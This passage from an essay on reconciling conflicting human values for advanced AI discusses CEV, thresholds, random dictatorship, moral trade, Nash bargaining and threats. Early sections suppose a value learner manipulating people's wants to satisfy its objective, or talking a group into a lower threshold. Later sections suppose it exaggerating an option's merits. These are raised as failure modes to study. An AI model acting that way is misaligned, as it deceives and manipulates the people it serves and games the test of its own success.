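Designers could set the thresholds themselves, for instance by requiring that no group end up worse off than it is now. One LessWrong commenter also compares futures with the present, and would be happy with one picked at random from the many worlds that people would love compared with today's. The no-worse-off threshold might be low for most people, but it also protects anyone who is doing well at others' expense. If A ruled the other groups and rated its present life at 90, only P would meet A's threshold, and B rates P at 10.

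The AI might also change the thresholds, just as a value learner might raise its score by changing what people want. In an example from *Morality as Fixed Computation*, an AI makes its programmer strongly want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms, and then supplies a lot of it. Yudkowsky adds that capping the AI's score doesn't solve this, because the AI would still have a reason to make the programmer want something it could almost certainly provide.

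Satisficing has the same weakness. When C needs 63 and R gives it 62, the easiest way to pass the test may be to talk C into needing less. Yudkowsky doesn't think designers could forbid the AI to change people, because talking to someone changes them. One commenter suggested defining people's values by what was true before the AI started running. The AI would then gain nothing by lowering C's threshold, but C would be stuck with its old threshold even if it had changed its mind for good reasons.

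### Options that expire

R might not stay available. If each year there is a 5% chance that something makes R impossible, such as one group seizing power, R is more likely than not to be gone after 14 years ($0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$). An AI that keeps waiting to avoid deciding could lose the only future that everyone accepts.

Keeping options open can therefore take a lot of work. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists it as one way to improve the future, through measures such as preventing autocracy once AI is very capable, governing the use of space, slowing an explosion in AI capabilities and making some commitments explicitly temporary. The three groups could apply the last of these by agreeing to R for twenty years and then reconsidering. This would protect them only if nobody had become powerful enough by then to ignore the agreement.

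If R is about to expire and every group finds it acceptable, the AI can choose it without imposing anything that a group rejects. If no future is acceptable to every group and the remaining ones are about to expire, satisficing does not settle the choice, and the groups need another procedure, such as drawing lots.

### Groups that will not settle

If A accepted only P, no future would be acceptable to every group. Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in *The Meaning of Right*, in which three people find a pie and one, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. He would tell the psychopath that fairness means a third of the pie each, even if not everyone thinks so, which in effect overrules the psychopath's threshold. He thinks politics and game theory might settle the dispute without violence, though the three still wouldn't agree on values.

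Designers could do this more systematically by working out what share of its highest rating every group could get at once. R gives A 70% of its highest rating and B and C about 65% of theirs, while P gives B only 10% and Q gives A only 15%. A group that insists on much more than 65% is therefore asking for more than every group could get at once. This limit seems reasonable, but A may reply that it deserves more because its cause is just, and if A is at its endpoint, no argument will change its mind.

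Someone could take this position without being selfish. A commenter called Unknown argued that nobody's morality exactly matches Yudkowsky's, so everyone else is morally obliged to stop him from building an AI that follows his. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's morality was probably within 1% of their own, and much better than having no AI or a paperclip-maker. A third, Sebastian Hagen, preferred an acceptable compromise on values to seeing civilisation destroyed. Both replies compare a future with what might happen instead, rather than an ideal. This is a good reason for most people to accept less than 100, but not for someone whose values are fragile in Carlsmith's sense, since a near miss might be worth as little to them as a disaster.

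Some groups might be easy to please if they could bear their rivals doing well. A later comment on the same post describes two possible "Morality Attractors". People at one want to raise the quality and length of the typical human life, while people at the other want to increase how far the typical life in their own group exceeds the typical life overall. The commenter says most civilised societies have behaved in the second way for most of history.

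If two groups each have to be better off than the other, no amount of wealth will satisfy both. Another commenter replied that past societies really wanted their own members to live well, and that clever speakers had appealed to this wish by pointing out how much better off those members were than some other group. If so, enough wealth could satisfy everyone. The commenter also predicted that people who knew the life story of everyone on the planet would care about them all. Knowing their life stories might make people care about strangers, but some of the bitterest feuds are between people who know each other well.

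An AI could refuse to count any wish about how other people live. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such wishes *external preferences* and argued that a utilitarian calculation should leave them out. Leaving them out would exclude the wish to see rivals do badly, but also Bob's objection to Sally's abortion and any free person's objection to slavery. To exclude spite but keep these objections, designers would have to judge which reasons should count, and people with different endpoints might never agree on that.

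### A minimum for the AI's conduct

*Position*, the 2026 paper that would let values differ above a fixed floor, sets a different kind of minimum. It rejects combined human preferences as a target, partly because people reward an AI for agreeing with them and some widely held values make societies corrupt or dysfunctional. It instead makes competence the AI's objective, meaning that the AI tracks reality well enough to solve the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how the AI does this. For example, it may not exaggerate how well a treatment works, even if doing so would make a patient more likely to take it and recover.

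Thresholds work similarly, in that no gain to B can make up for a future A finds unacceptable. But a threshold applies to the future a group gets, and the group itself rates that future. The floor applies to what the AI does, measured by something other than people's approval. For example, designers could check the AI's accuracy by scoring its forecasts.

An AI could therefore pass one test and fail the other. If C needed 63, the AI could get R accepted by exaggerating to C how good R is, which the floor forbids. Or an honest and lawful AI could help B and C bring about Q by legal means, leaving A with 15. The two tests also treat local customs differently. If every group thought bribery was normal, they might all accept a future in which AI helped officials take bribes, but *Position* would forbid that help however many people approved.

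One practical advantage of the floor is that the AI can always satisfy its constraints by refusing a request. No option is guaranteed to meet the thresholds, because doing nothing also leads to some future, which A might find unacceptable.

*Position* calls the floor non-negotiable but allows some compromise over how strict it is. Users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so the AI may write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. The paper accepts a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's, to be raised as institutions allow. Where the law requires an omission, as under Europe's "right to be forgotten", the AI would omit as little as the law allows and disclose the requirement if it could. So someone still has to decide how strict the floor should be, just as someone has to set the thresholds.

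An AI could have both. In the hospital dispute, the floor would require it to tell Bob and Sally the truth about what a fetus can feel and what the law permits. Their thresholds would determine whether both could accept a law allowing only early abortions. If Bob could not accept any abortion and Sally could not accept any ban, no law would pass, even if the AI had been honest with them.

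## Stopping early, drawing lots and dividing the future

If no law is acceptable to both Bob and Sally, an AI could still avoid declaring one of their endpoints the best. It could follow their reflection only part of the way, leave the choice to chance, or give each of them resources to use as they like.

### Stopping while the direction is clear

Oleg Trott's 2024 LessWrong post *Alignment* suggests telling an AI to do what a given person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully "for a while". This calls for a modest amount of reflection, which doesn't have to reach an endpoint.

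One reason to stop there came from the commenter who compared extrapolation to a smooth-looking valley with many small dips at the bottom. The commenter would give the extrapolation only moderately more thinking power than humans have, and use it where it still gives a sensible result. On this view, CEV shows an AI which way to head, but designers shouldn't expect it to define a single destination.

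A rough calculation shows when stopping early would help. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* pictures moral reflection as a partly random walk through a space of views. Suppose Fred's mistakes put him 100 units from the views he would hold without them, and each year of reflection halves that distance. Each year also shifts his views by about 3 units in a random direction, for no reason he could defend. After $n$ years, his average squared distance from the corrected views is

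$$\left(\frac{100}{2^n}\right)^2 + 9n.$$

This is about 183 after three years, 55 after five and 180 after twenty, so Fred should stop after five. By then he has corrected most of his mistakes, and further reflection mainly adds wandering. But if he had many mistakes and corrected them at a steady rate, he should keep going, because the corrections would add up faster than the wandering. The best stopping point therefore depends on how many mistakes he has left, which is one of the things the extrapolation was supposed to reveal. Some of the wandering may also not be error. If Fred slowly comes to love solitude, he might count that as part of growing up.

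Designers could look for the stopping point by extrapolating Fred many times, with the arguments in different orders, and stopping when the results start to separate. The AI would have to compute a little past that point to find it, but it wouldn't have to act on what it computed. But runs can separate for a while and then come back together. Under the culture-and-freedom rule, people who start at 0.1 and 0.3 move apart for three rounds before both reach 1, so this test would stop them almost immediately. The AI has to look much further ahead to find out whether a gap will close.

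Fred's runs may also diverge sooner on some questions than on others. They might always agree about torture but split within a week over what to do with a galaxy. Designers could choose a stopping point for each question, although Fred's answers to some questions will depend on his answers to others. They would also need to extrapolate far enough to correct serious mistakes. Yudkowsky thought Fred might need long education and argument before he gave up his plan to murder Steve, so a very cautious designer could stop the extrapolation while Fred still wanted to kill him.

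None of this works if people start in different basins. Under the same rule, people at 0.1 and −0.1 move in opposite directions from the first round, so the AI has no shared direction to follow before it stops. Stopping early does keep them closer together, and they might both tolerate a policy halfway between their views. But they will probably keep thinking after the AI stops extrapolating, and each will like the halfway policy less as they approach their own endpoint.

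When human values conflict with each other or with reality, the valley commenter would favour whatever increases evolutionary fitness, but wouldn't want the population to grow fast unless people were spreading into space. This tie-breaker would give an answer for Bob and Sally, but neither of them thinks the number of surviving descendants determines whether abortion is right or wrong.

Another LessWrong commenter thought CEV should perhaps be "a little bit lazy on purpose", and used dogs as an example. A dog wants to lead the pack and gorge on raw meat. Humans could design a gentler paradise where dogs are equal and learn to enjoy art, and the commenter doubts the dogs would complain once there. Someone replied that not complaining about a result afterwards is different from willingly choosing it. That seems right to me, especially since the designers would have removed the dogs' wish to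 dominate, their main reason to complain.

### Drawing lots

If several endpoints are all good, an AI could pick one at random. Paperclips need not be among the good ones just because CEV can have many answers. The LessWrong user orthonormal, who came up with the thousand copies of Christiano, would be content with a random draw from the class of similar procedures, as long as whoever ran the chosen one did so honestly.

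This is a good reply to the claim that a result is worthless if it depends on arbitrary details. Someone with two excellent job offers can toss a coin and be happy with either. One commenter makes the same point about whole futures, asking who would care if something arbitrary moved us from Good World #4 to Good World #36. Another objects that people disagree so often that chance would enter almost every decision. That needn't matter if the options are good, but separate draws could combine badly, such as by putting a hospital on one side of a river and its only road on the other. A single draw between complete plans would avoid this.

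It matters much more whether everyone thinks the endpoints are good. Suppose there are ten, and Sally rates nine of them at 90 and the tenth at −1,000. Her average from an even draw is

$$\frac{9 \times 90 - 1{,}000}{10} = -19,$$

which is worse than a future she rates at 0. The nine good endpoints don't make up for the chance of the terrible one. Someone also has to decide which procedures go into the draw. A thousand copies of Bob might reflect as honestly as a thousand copies of Christiano, and Sally could still dread the result.

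Social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences, has a rule called *random dictatorship*. It draws one person, with equal odds for everyone, and adopts that person's favourite option. An option that 40% of people like best therefore has a 40% chance of winning, while under majority vote it could have none. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answer counts only if they are drawn, and then they get what they asked for. In 1977, the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that when there are at least three options, this rule and versions of it with unequal odds are the only ones that give nobody a reason to lie and never pick an option that everybody likes less than another.

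Random dictatorship has a serious drawback: it can guarantee a future that somebody finds terrible, as it does in the earlier example with three groups. A's favourite is P, B and C both prefer Q, and all three rate the compromise, R, at 62 or higher. The rule picks P, which B rates at 10, a third of the time, and Q, which A rates at 15, two-thirds of the time. It never picks R. On average, A gets 43, B gets 70 and C gets 77, so B and C still do better than they would under R.

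The economist Andrés Salamanca bases a theory of bargaining on a milder version, *conditional random dictatorship*. The person drawn must choose something at least as good for the others as having no agreement, so that they would still take part. If failing to agree would leave each group with a future it rates at 30, A can't choose P, and B and C can't choose Q, so whoever is drawn has to choose R. But if failing to agree would leave A with 5, B and C could still choose Q, so the condition gives little protection to a group that would fare badly without an agreement.

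Random dictatorship can be dangerous even if the draw is never held. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested settling conflicts between moral theories through an imaginary parliament, where delegates for each theory negotiate. In the original version, a delegate chosen at random becomes dictator if the negotiations fail. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing the danger this fallback creates when some people genuinely want others to suffer.

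Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, everyone else has a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100:

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

An empty future is worth 0 to them, which is slightly better, so they would give the whole future to the 1% in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations.

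A commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good* argues that one version of this example has been common in history. Many people have sincerely believed that heretics deserve eternal torture. Someone who still believed this after reflection would think they were doing good, not acting out of malice.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a LessWrong post about this flaw in the parliamentary design, proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them. The heretics could then resist their enemies' wish to torture them, which seems much better than letting those enemies bargain with that wish. The proposal would be harder to apply to Bob's wish to stop Sally's abortion. Sally would get some influence because the wish refers to her, but Bob thinks it also refers to the fetus.

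A designer could also have the result checked before the AI acts on it. Arbital describes a check for ordinary CEV that might screen a random draw too. The AI would extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and ask them only whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow. If they said yes, it would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore others' welfare if it had the power to. The contributors would then vote on this second result, and the AI would shut down if they rejected that too. This would block an outcome that the contributors recognised as horrible, but people outside the project would have no veto.

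### Trading across moral views

The groups could also make a deal. Toby Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), examines trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to Paul's cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better as a result, though neither has changed the other's mind.

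People can trade even if they are on opposite sides of an issue. Rebecca plans to give \$1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give \$1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the \$2,000 to Oxfam instead. Ord shows that the deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Rebecca then values the two opposing donations together as much as \$500 for gun rights, so she should accept the deal if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

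Bob and Sally could do the same with donations to pro-life and pro-choice groups. They would fund something they both support, and neither would gain an advantage in the dispute, but the law on abortion would stay as it was.

Some trades need a lottery to get started. Ord describes two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own moral project. They would achieve more as a team, but each would slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. Say that working alone is worth 5 to each of them, and teaming up is worth 10 to the person whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither will simply agree to join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 7 for each. They could also choose one project and have its owner give money to a charity that the other person prefers. Ord finds that these side payments usually beat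 the lottery when the two people differ enough in how they value charities, at least when the payments are small.

Trades like these need two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, a problem she could address by having them both put down a deposit. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord thinks is much harder to check because even Paul may not know. An AI that could extrapolate people accurately might be able to tell them whether he would have.

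Actual markets for moral trade have barely started. Before the 2012 US presidential election, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal questions. The Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 when asked for advice.

A moral trade only has to look good to the people making it. Others might think it makes the world worse, although Ord expects most of these side effects to be positive if people of all views take part. He also worries about perverse incentives, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. People also won't agree to do things they consider forbidden. If Bob thinks it is always wrong to help with an abortion, he can't offer to help with some to prevent others, but he could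 offer to pay for childcare if that would lead some women to choose differently.

### How to divide what two groups both want

Many trades may benefit both sides, so they still need to choose one. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. There should be no other option that both sides prefer. Two sides in identical positions should get the same. Multiplying one side's ratings by a constant shouldn't affect the outcome, and neither should removing options that nobody was going to choose. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree.

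Take a world with only two groups, A and B. If A gets a share $a$ of the resources, it values that at $a$, so every extra bit is worth the same. B values the rest at $\sqrt{1-a}$, so its first few resources matter most. If they fail to agree, both get 0. Nash's rule therefore maximizes

$$a\sqrt{1-a}.$$

This is highest at $a = 2/3$, where A values its share at 0.67 and B values its share at $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$. From there, any change that raises one side's gain by 1% lowers the other's by at least 1%. Both sides prefer this split to an even lottery for everything, which would be worth 0.5 to each.

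A big advantage of Nash's rule over averaging is that the result doesn't depend on how anyone compares A's ratings with B's. If we doubled B's ratings, Nash's rule would still give A two-thirds, but an AI that maximized the total would cut A's share from three-quarters to nothing.

But the result depends heavily on what would happen without an agreement. If A could get 0.4 on its own and B still nothing, A's share would rise to 80%, and B's value would fall to about 0.45. Nash bargaining gives more to the group that would do better without a deal, which may just be the more powerful one. Designers who wanted a fairer result could choose a fairer starting point, but they would have to defend that choice to both groups.

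Now suppose that B is horrified by A's way of life, and any amount of it lowers an outcome's value to B by a fixed 1. The split is then worth $0.58 - 1 = -0.42$ to B. The lottery is worth 1 to B if it wins and −1 if it loses, for an average of 0. B now prefers the lottery because it offers an even chance of a world without A's way of life, which the split guarantees will exist. B would reject every other split too, since its share would never be worth enough to make up for the loss of 1.

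The two groups could still bargain over the odds. If B's chance of winning were 75%, the lottery would be worth 0.5 to B and 0.25 to A, both better than nothing. Nash's rule gives the same odds. But if A wins, B has to live in a future it rates at −1 and might regret having agreed.

Division works better if B's loss grows with A's share. If B lost $a$ instead of a fixed 1, Nash's rule would give A about 32%, and the split would be worth about 0.51 to B. So it matters a lot whether B wants less of something or can't bear any of it. One LessWrong commenter would let individuals and small groups apply their values more strongly within their own boundaries, as happens with homes, private property and countries. That would suit people who love different kinds of music, but it wouldn't satisfy Bob if Sally's hospital were just across the border.

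### Trade between galaxies, and threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to share the right values, but they think a minority might, and that it could get much of what it wants through trade. They count a group as small as about one person in a million as a meaningful minority. For example, a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar can acquire most of them despite owning a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money.

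Some futures might be just as easy to divide. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly familiar life, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach, both could come very close to their ideal. Groups could also trade if one is more patient than another, or more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier by finding them quickly and enforcing contracts.

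Two groups can sometimes use the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a *hybrid good*. People with similar views may have less to gain from trade than people with very different ones. Two people who agree that worship matters but believe in different gods may find no activity they both value, though either might make a deal with an environmentalist.

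Trade helps much less if both groups value each extra galaxy as much as the last and want to use it in a very particular way. If neither wants anything that the other can provide with little sacrifice, they can't do much better than keep their own shares, so the result depends on what they controlled to begin with. As a rough guess, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, these altruists would be about one in a hundred of those who want ever more resources. Even if the altruists were right about what is good, they might get only a small part of what they wanted.

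Threats could make trade do more harm than good. In the Nash example, suppose A can credibly threaten to do something worth −0.5 to B if the talks fail, without losing anything itself. Under Nash's rule, A then gets about 81% instead of 67%, and the value of B's share falls by about a quarter, from 0.58 to 0.43, even though A never carries out the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with the right moral view might be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to people who threaten freely.

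If someone does carry out a threat, the damage could be enormous. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some bad things may be cheaper to produce. As in Cederborg's example, using 1% of resources to create something a hundred times as bad as the rest is good would cancel all the good. How much trade would achieve therefore depends on which moral view is correct. On a *bounded* view, there is a limit to how good a future can be, while on an unbounded view more resources can always make it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach roughly these conclusions about a future that captures most of the achievable value:

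| If the correct moral view is | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded, with goods offsetting bads and neither weighing much more | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with bads weighing much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Unbounded, with bads not weighing much more | Uncertain | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups want incompatible things |
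| Unbounded, with bads weighing much more | Unlikely | Unlikely if other groups want incompatible things |

MacAskill and Moorhouse are very unsure which view is correct, so they recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to groups that are easy to satisfy. In the Milky Way example, the utilitarians give up one galaxy and the majority gets nearly everything it wants. But MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, and they aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system against threats, or that it would last. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because they fear that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely.

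Trade can also fail for more familiar reasons. If a few people hold all the power, minority views may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority could ban something it hardly cares about, such as an unusual kind of digital life, before the minority that values it could offer anything in return. The timing of a bargain also matters. Someone might want a comfortable life first and then as many galaxies as possible. If they bargained today, a comfortable life might satisfy most of what they want. Once they were rich, they would bargain only over galaxies and be much harder to satisfy.

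*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that people who want the future to stay recognisably human might compromise with people who want radically different successors, perhaps by dividing the galaxies between them. Whether that works depends on whether the first group only wants a human future for itself or thinks that replacing humanity is terrible wherever it happens.

### Living together without a shared goal

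Trades and bargains start from what each side wants, but people also settle many conflicts through habits and rules that nobody negotiated. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* rejects the idea that all of humanity shares a hidden goal. It describes a society as a group that stays stable because it has ways of resolving conflicts. People keep their different aims and rely on a shared sense of what is appropriate to know how to behave around each other.

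What is appropriate depends on the setting and can be quite arbitrary. A joke that suits a comedy forum may get someone banned from a technical support forum. People enforce the rules among strangers with approval and disapproval, and sometimes with laws. Friends can work out their own rules, such as taking turns to pay for dinner. An AI that followed this approach would learn how to act in each place and role, without having to work out whose moral view was correct.

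For Bob and Sally, this might mean a hospital that performs early abortions but lets any doctor refuse to take part. Bob could work there without assisting, and Sally could find a willing doctor. They might both obey the rule for years because it is the rule, even if it doesn't meet Bob's threshold for a good future. Real societies contain many people like Bob, who think some legal practice is gravely wrong but still live with neighbours who disagree.

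Still, according to the paper, a shared sense of what is appropriate can also stabilise bad behaviour. In a society that kept slaves, people might have considered it highly inappropriate to help someone escape. An AI that learned the local rules would have learned that one too, and would have needed some further standard to reject it. Customs also mostly reflect the people who can enforce them, which leaves out animals and, in Bob's view, fetuses.

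These arrangements work partly because no one can ignore everyone else for long. A person who breaks the rules may lose friends, pay a fine or go to prison. If A controlled an AI far more capable than anything B had, B's disapproval might not matter to A, and A would have little reason to keep to a custom or bargain it no longer liked.
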